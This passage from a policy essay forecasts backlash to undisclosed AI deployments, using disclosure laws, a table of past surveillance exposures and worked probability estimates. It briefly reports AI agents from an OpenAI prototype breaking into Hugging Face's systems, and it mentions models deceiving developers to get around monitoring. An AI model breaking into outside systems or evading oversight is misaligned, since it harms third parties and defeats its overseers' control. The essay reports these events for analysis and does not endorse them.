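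The July break-ins count against that conclusion because they showed how much damage a skilled model can do without its safeguards. But they also weaken the other side's assumption that a model is safely contained while it stays in the laboratory. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said that no single company "working in secret" would solve AI safety. His business depends on sharing models openly, so he would have said this anyway, though he had also just been the victim of the break-ins.

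The last argument for secrecy is that announcing a breakthrough makes competitors race harder. Kokotajlo used to believe this, but he now expects them to race about as hard as they can regardless. That may be too strong, since a dramatic announcement can still bring a rival more money or political support. The AI Futures Project's other essay gives the worry more weight when a company releases a model, because competitors can then use it in their own research. The essay calls this "plausibly the biggest downside" of releasing models, but argues that the benefits are larger.

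Much of this dispute is about access, but a company can describe a model without letting anyone use it, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April. Fear of misuse is a good reason to limit access to a model, but not to hide that it exists. Only the arguments about racing and theft favor hiding it, and a company that accepts them could still tell a government in confidence. Stix and colleagues propose roughly this, as do Delaney and Acharya. Kokotajlo would object that a government can help the company keep the secret.

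### Who has to be told

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers internal use of AI models. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they govern internal use and protect unreleased models from theft, according to Latham & Watkins' *California assumes role as lead US regulator of AI*. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model before they offer it to third parties, as Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) explains. They don't have to publish this report for a model they use only internally.

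Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. According to the bill digest published by Plural Policy, these summaries go through a confidential channel and are exempt from the state's public records law. The exemption prevents journalists from obtaining them through records requests, which is how they exposed Hemisphere and Clearview.

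Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, and the public records exemption covers these reports. The narrow definition of these incidents includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so lawyers could argue about whether a similar break-in would count.

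SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities or to certain colleagues. It doesn't give the same protection to those who go to a newspaper. The law may make public exposure a little less likely, because a worried employee now has a safer alternative. But if the state ignores the report, the employee has a much stronger story to give the press.

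New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has similar requirements but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. The EU's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than $10^{25}$ computing operations pose systemic risk, and requires their developers to notify regulators, test the models and reduce the risks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) notes that these disclosures go to regulators, not the public. The duties apply to models on the European market. The act's preamble excludes purely internal uses that aren't essential to a product and don't affect people's rights, so a company with a secret research model could argue that the duties don't apply to it.

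Some outsiders now work inside the companies. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given six people from METR access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups can publish independently within an agreed scope, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Stix and several co-authors wrote their paper on internal deployment while working at Apollo.

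| Information about an internal model | State regulator | Embedded evaluators | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's rules for internal use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Its capabilities before release | Only what risk summaries mention | Within the agreed scope | No duty to tell |
| Assessments of catastrophic risk | Summaries | Within the agreed scope | No, unless the company offers the model to others |
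| A break-in that injures nobody | Doubtful | Probably | If the company or the victim speaks |

The scope of an evaluator's work can matter more than its independence. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to study only July 7 to 13, so their review did not cover the June 27 decision to let the test continue. The public learned of that decision from OpenAI's own report. Forlini noted in August that OpenAI still had not published the instructions it gave the agents.

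Under these arrangements, an exposure could also reveal that officials or evaluators had known about the model. A company that had told California about its model could say that it followed the law, and critics might then blame the officials for keeping quiet. Evaluators who had seen the model and published nothing would also lose credibility.

### Facts that would turn indifference into backlash

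News that a company has a better model than it sells will probably interest investors but few other people, even if the company has used the model for several months. As a rough guess, such news alone has a 5 percent chance of leading to a subpoena or formal investigation within three months. If the model has harmed an outside organization, the chance is probably better than even. Mythos and the Hugging Face break-in support this view, but they are only two cases.

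An identifiable victim would make the most difference to how people react. Hugging Face could investigate, publish its evidence and set the timetable. But a technology company is not a very sympathetic victim. News of the same break-in at a hospital that had to turn patients away would reach people who never read about AI.

Documents showing that managers knew of a danger and carried on would also matter a great deal, because people would then be arguing about what somebody did on a particular day, not about future risk, which experts can dispute indefinitely. OpenAI's alert of June 27 is a mild example, because the staff on duty seem to have misjudged the alert. An email in which an executive overruled them to meet a deadline would be far worse.

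A false statement would have a similar effect, and it would also give prosecutors grounds for a case. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company could defend keeping an internal model secret on security grounds, but it would find it much harder to defend telling a regulator or an evaluator that the model didn't exist.

Finally, the reaction would change if the model turned out to have affected ordinary people. In the Rutgers survey, 76 percent wanted companies to disclose when AI makes decisions about customers. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that eight in ten Americans want the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. If an internal model had been reading customers' private conversations or choosing which employees to dismiss, the exposure would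 reveal a group of people who had already been harmed and might sue, so past reactions to secret surveillance programs would again be a good guide.

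## A worked forecast for three undisclosed AI deployments

People who compare a new situation with the past often stop at one case that supports what they already expect. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, tested a more disciplined method on eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover bid and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. They sent experts short descriptions of the conflicts, disguised where necessary, with three to six possible outcomes for each.

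Some of the experts simply chose an outcome. Others listed similar cases, rated each one's similarity from 0 to 10, and matched each case's ending to one of the possible outcomes. The researchers then followed a fixed rule and used the outcome matched to the most similar case as the forecast.

| Method | Correct (%) | Number of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 28 | |
| Experts' own judgment | 32 | 106 |
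| Structured analogies, all forecasts | 46 | 97 |
| Structured analogies from experts who listed one case | 38 | 53 |
| Structured analogies from experts who listed two or more | 56 | 44 |
| As above, with direct experience of the closest case | 60 | 23 |

In 22 forecasts, experts departed from what their own listed cases implied. They were right in 25 percent of these forecasts, while the fixed rule would have been right in 45 percent.

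Eight conflicts are a small sample, and the researchers did not assign experts to methods at random. People who can recall several similar cases may be better forecasters whatever method they use. Even with structured analogies, more than half the forecasts were wrong.

Later tests found smaller gains from a simplified version, in which the experts made the final forecast themselves. In *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (2014), Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues asked 55 experts to predict how many people would take up two government programs, including a laptop subsidy for students. Listing similar cases reduced the average error by 8.4 percent, while a group of five experts who discussed their cases reduced it by 54.4 percent. In *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami asked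 business students how many of a disguised space mission's goals it would achieve. Working alone, 23 percent of the students chose the right answer, compared with 27 percent after listing similar missions and 57 percent of the discussion groups.

These results are weaker evidence for discussion than they seem. The dinner involved only one group, and its members had a lot of expertise. The students had already answered the same question twice before they met, and they had internet access during the meeting. Green and Armstrong found no benefit from collaboration. It still seems worth having two people choose and code the cases separately and then compare notes, because this takes little effort and may catch mistakes.

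Good forecasters also seem to look at similar cases. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, found that the best performers in US intelligence forecasting tournaments mentioned comparison cases more often in their explanations. That doesn't prove the comparisons made them accurate, and the researchers warn that a crude comparison set can include cases that don't belong together.

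Asking a language model to follow the same advice may not help much. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on four models, using 100 questions. Telling the models to start from how often similar events had happened lowered their average squared error by 0.011, from a typical level of about 0.21. A reduction that small could easily be chance. These were 2024 models, so newer ones may respond differently.

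### How seventeen exposures turned out

The table codes each exposure by what followed. A dash means that nobody measured the outcome or no reaction is known, which is weaker than evidence that nothing happened. "Trust" covers customers leaving and foreign authorities acting against the operator or its supplier.

| Exposure | Targets | Opinion | Employees | Policy | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
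| SHAMROCK and MINARET, 1975 | Domestic | – | – | Restricted after three years | – |
| ECHELON, 1998 | Foreign | – | – | Unchanged | – |
| NSA wiretapping, 2005 | Domestic | No shift | – | Mostly legalized | – |
| NSA phone records, 2006 | Domestic | No shift | – | Unchanged | – |
| SWIFT tracking, 2006 | Both | – | – | Legalized with safeguards | European conditions after four years |
| NSA phone records, 2013 | Domestic | 15-point shift | – | Restricted after almost two years | Germany dropped Verizon |
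| PRISM, 2013 | Foreign | Same leak | – | Unchanged | EU court struck down data agreements |
| Baltimore's plane, 2016 | Domestic | – | – | Stopped within months, revived in 2020 | – |
| Google's work on Maven, 2018 | Foreign | – | Google withdrew | Moved | – |
| New Orleans police and Palantir, 2018 | Domestic | – | – | Ended within weeks | – |
| Clearview AI, 2020 | Domestic | – | – | Restricted in a few states | European fines |
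| Crypto AG, 2020 | Foreign | No fall in Swiss confidence | – | Already largely over | Muted reaction abroad |
| Flock searches, 2025 | Domestic | – | – | Ended in a few cities | Some cities left |
| Microsoft's work for Israeli intelligence, 2025 | Foreign | – | Microsoft withdrew in part | Reportedly moved | – |
| Claude in the Maduro raid, 2026 | Foreign | – | – | Moved | Pentagon dropped Anthropic |
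| Claude Mythos, 2026 | None | – | – | Internal use unchanged | – |
| OpenAI's research prototype, 2026 | Other companies | No clear shift | – | OpenAI shut it down | – |

The table leaves out programs their owners announced, such as Total Information Awareness, and products nobody used, such as Dragonfly. It also leaves out quieter exposures, such as Carnivore and Hemisphere, so counts based on it probably overstate backlash.

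### From a count to a probability

Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) mention a reply to people who doubt that a probability can mean anything for an event without precedent. The reply is that every event is unique in some way, and whether it has precedents depends on how one defines the comparison set. A secret AI system is new as a technology, but it may be the latest of many programs in which an agency searched its own citizens' records with a company's help.

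Eight exposures in the table involved domestic targets and a private supplier: SHAMROCK, NSA wiretapping, both phone-records stories, Baltimore, New Orleans, Clearview and Flock. Three of these, the 2013 phone-records leak, Baltimore and New Orleans, led to a policy reversal within two years. Clearview and Flock don't count as reversals because most of their police customers could keep using them.

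The simple share is 3 in 8, or 38 percent. With so few cases, it's safer to use the rule of thumb from the Section 702 estimate, which gives

$$\frac{3+1}{8+2}=40\%.$$

The rule adds two imaginary cases to the count, one with a reversal and one without. This prevents a forecaster from concluding that something is impossible because it didn't happen in four cases. The rule follows from assuming that, before anyone looked at the cases, every rate from 0 to 100 percent was equally likely. Under that assumption, the true rate has a 90 percent chance of lying between 17 and 66 percent.

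Even that interval is too narrow. It accounts for chance in a small sample but not for poorly chosen cases, and it treats the 2006 and 2013 exposures as independent although they concerned the same program. The estimate also depends on how the cases are coded. It falls to 30 percent if Baltimore doesn't count because the plane came back. People are also bad at judging how uncertain they should be. When Nikolopoulos and colleagues asked unaided experts for ranges with a 90 percent chance of containing the answer, only about 38 percent of the ranges contained it.

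The forecaster then multiplies this figure by the chance that the program comes to light, and adjusts for differences between the new program and the old ones, naming each difference and its size. Green and Armstrong's results with experts suggest keeping these adjustments few and checking the closest case separately. Forecasts based on the closest case's ending were right 46 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for forecasts based on the ending that most of the cases shared. But one case isn't enough to estimate a probability, so it makes sense to start with the count and then use the closest case to look for what the count missed.

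The three deployments below and their inputs are invented. To count in the forecast, exposure has to happen within a year, and the backlash within two years after that.

### An unreleased model used for research

Suppose a company uses a new model for its own research for six months and plans to release it afterward. About 300 employees know about the model. The launch will probably reveal it within the year, so the forecast is about whether the public learns about it before the launch.

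The closest cases are Mythos and OpenAI's prototype, and one of the two ended after exposure. The rule gives $(1+1)/(2+2)$, or 50 percent, the same as with no cases at all. It's more useful to ask why the two cases ended differently. OpenAI's model had broken into another company's systems, while Mythos had harmed nobody.

Assume that there is a 2 percent chance that the new model harms an outsider during the six months. If it does, exposure has a 60 percent chance, because the victim may notice, and the company or a regulator then ends or restricts its use half the time. If it doesn't, exposure before the launch has a 4 percent chance, slightly above the highest leak estimate for a group this size, and a reversal then has a 3 percent chance. The overall chance of exposure followed by reversal is

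$$0.98\times0.04\times0.03+0.02\times0.60\times0.50\approx0.7\%.$$

About five-sixths of the forecast probability comes from the small chance of harm. The forecast would be 0.1 percent if harm were impossible and 3 percent if harm had a 10 percent chance. Multiplying the average chance of exposure by the average chance of a reversal would give only 0.2 percent, which is too low because harm makes both more likely.

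Other kinds of backlash look unlikely. Most of the staff who know about the model use it, and the public barely noticed the Hugging Face break-in. Safety staff might object if managers had ignored their warnings, but they would need to persuade colleagues who depend on the model for their work.

### A classified targeting aid used abroad

Suppose the US military uses a classified system, built on a company's AI model, to suggest targets in another country, and about 3,000 people know about it. The simpler leak formula, which has no ceiling, gives a 1 to 52 percent chance of exposure within a year. Secrecy law discourages staff from talking, but reporters look closely at military operations, and they learned of Claude's role in the Maduro raid within weeks. A 10 to 40 percent chance of exposure within a year seems reasonable.

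Four exposures match on both foreign targets and a private supplier: PRISM, Maven, Microsoft and the Maduro raid. None has led to a policy reversal within two years, although two years haven't yet passed since the raid's exposure. The rule of succession puts the probability of a reversal within two years at $1/6$, or 17 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 1 to 45 percent.

That starting figure is probably too high, because the rule adds an imaginary reversal to only four real cases. It would take 18 cases without a reversal for the rule to give 5 percent. But Congress has never ended an American program because of what it did to foreigners, and that longer record justifies an estimate of about 5 percent. Lowering the estimate further because the targets are foreign would count that fact twice, since the targets in all four matching cases were also foreign.

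With a 25 percent chance of exposure, the chance of exposure followed by reversal is about 1.3 percent. Even if exposure were certain, the chance of reversal would be 5 percent, so the result depends mainly on where the targets are. If documents showed that officials had also used the system on Americans, the forecaster would need to replace these four cases with the domestic ones.

Staff pressure preceded a full or partial withdrawal in two of the four cases, which puts the estimate for employees at 50 percent. Adding Nimbus and Google's 2026 contract, where the protesters lost, lowers it to $3/8$, or 38 percent. The estimate also depends on whether staff organize at all and how the government treats a supplier that refuses. If a large protest has an even chance of happening and a one in three chance of success, the estimate is 17 percent. If the government punishes companies that withdraw,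 it falls to 2 or 3 percent. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is a recent example of such punishment, so the lower end is more plausible.

Foreign distrust followed the exposure of PRISM, but the people the program affected included citizens of rich allies with strong courts. People in a war zone usually have neither a court that can restrict the supplier nor a contract to cancel. This forecast therefore puts the chance that another customer or government acts against the supplier at 5 to 20 percent.

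### An AI search of citizens' purchased data

In the last example, a US federal agency buys Americans' location and shopping records from data brokers. It then uses AI to search the records for people worth investigating. About 1,000 employees and contractors know about the program.

At the highest leak rate, the same formula gives insiders about a 22 percent chance of exposing the search within a year. Outsiders may discover it too, because the agency has to pay the brokers and those payments leave records. If outsiders have a 35 percent chance, the combined chance of exposure is $1-0.78\times0.65$, or 49 percent. If insiders have a 2 percent chance and outsiders 8 percent, the combined chance is about 10 percent.

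The eight domestic cases give a 40 percent chance of reversal after exposure, or odds of 0.67. Three differences justify changing this:

- Two of the three reversals were city programs, and a federal agency is harder to stop. Halve the odds.
- The cases are better known than average, so they probably overstate backlash. Divide the odds by 1.5.
- The incoming Congress looks less friendly to domestic surveillance. Multiply the odds by 1.25.

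$$\frac{0.40}{0.60}\times\frac{1}{2}\times\frac{1}{1.5}\times1.25\approx0.28$$

Odds of 0.28 are a probability of about 22 percent. None of the three multipliers comes from a measurement, but readers can change any they disagree with. For example, someone who thinks a federal agency is as easy to stop as a city can change that multiplier and get 36 percent.

Total Information Awareness is the closest case in substance, though its managers announced it. Some of its tools moved to the NSA, so a transfer to another agency is a likely outcome here, even if Congress closes the office that ran the search. Such a transfer wouldn't count as a reversal.

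At a 30 percent chance of exposure, the combined estimate is about 7 percent. The estimate depends most on the chance of exposure. Raising that chance from 10 to 50 percent raises the estimate from 2 to 11 percent, while raising the chance of a reversal from 10 to 35 percent raises the estimate from 3 to about 10 percent. The most useful research would therefore be to check whether the agency's purchases appear in public contract records.

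These are illustrative ranges for all three deployments. They express judgment about the inputs and are not statistical intervals.

| Outcome (percent) | Research model | Targeting aid | Data search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure within a year (for the research model, before its launch) | 4–10 | 10–40 | 10–50 |
| If exposed, opinion shifts by at least 10 points | 1–3 | 2–8 | 5–20 |
| If exposed, staff pressure leads the company to withdraw | 1–5 | 2–15 | 3–15 |
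| If exposed, policy reversal | 3–30 | 2–10 | 10–35 |
| If exposed, another customer or a foreign authority acts | 2–10 | 5–20 | 25–50 |
| Exposure followed by policy reversal | 0.1–3 | 0.2–4 | 1–18 |

Applying the rule to the three NSA exposures that pollsters tracked would give $2/5$, or 40 percent, for public opinion on the data search. The estimate in the table is much lower because those exposures were unusually big stories.

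### Mistakes that change the answer

Counting only scandals would have made the starting estimate for the data-search forecast too high. Someone who remembered the 2013 phone-records leak, Baltimore, New Orleans and Clearview, but forgot the other four cases, would count three reversals in four, and the rule would give 67 percent instead of 40. The 2006 phone-records story is the easiest to miss, because the same program became famous seven years later.

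Forecasters can easily mistake a company's withdrawal for the end of a program. In the Maven, Microsoft and Maduro raid cases, a supplier stopped providing some or all of its services, but the military or intelligence work continued or was reportedly about to move elsewhere. In the targeting example, counting these three cases as reversals would raise the total from none in four to three in four, and the starting estimate from 17 percent to 67 percent.

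One-day spikes, like the 295 percent rise in ChatGPT deletions, are an especially misleading measure of how customers react. A forecast about lost trust should specify the share of customers who will leave over at least a month.

A low chance of backlash also isn't evidence that secrecy was justified. The estimate for the targeting aid is low mainly because the people it might wrongly select can't vote in American elections and seldom have a way to sue. Both would be true even if the system were wrong half the time. Judging whether the military should have kept it secret would require knowing how often it makes mistakes, who checks its suggestions and what disclosure would have revealed to an enemy, none of which the forecast covers.
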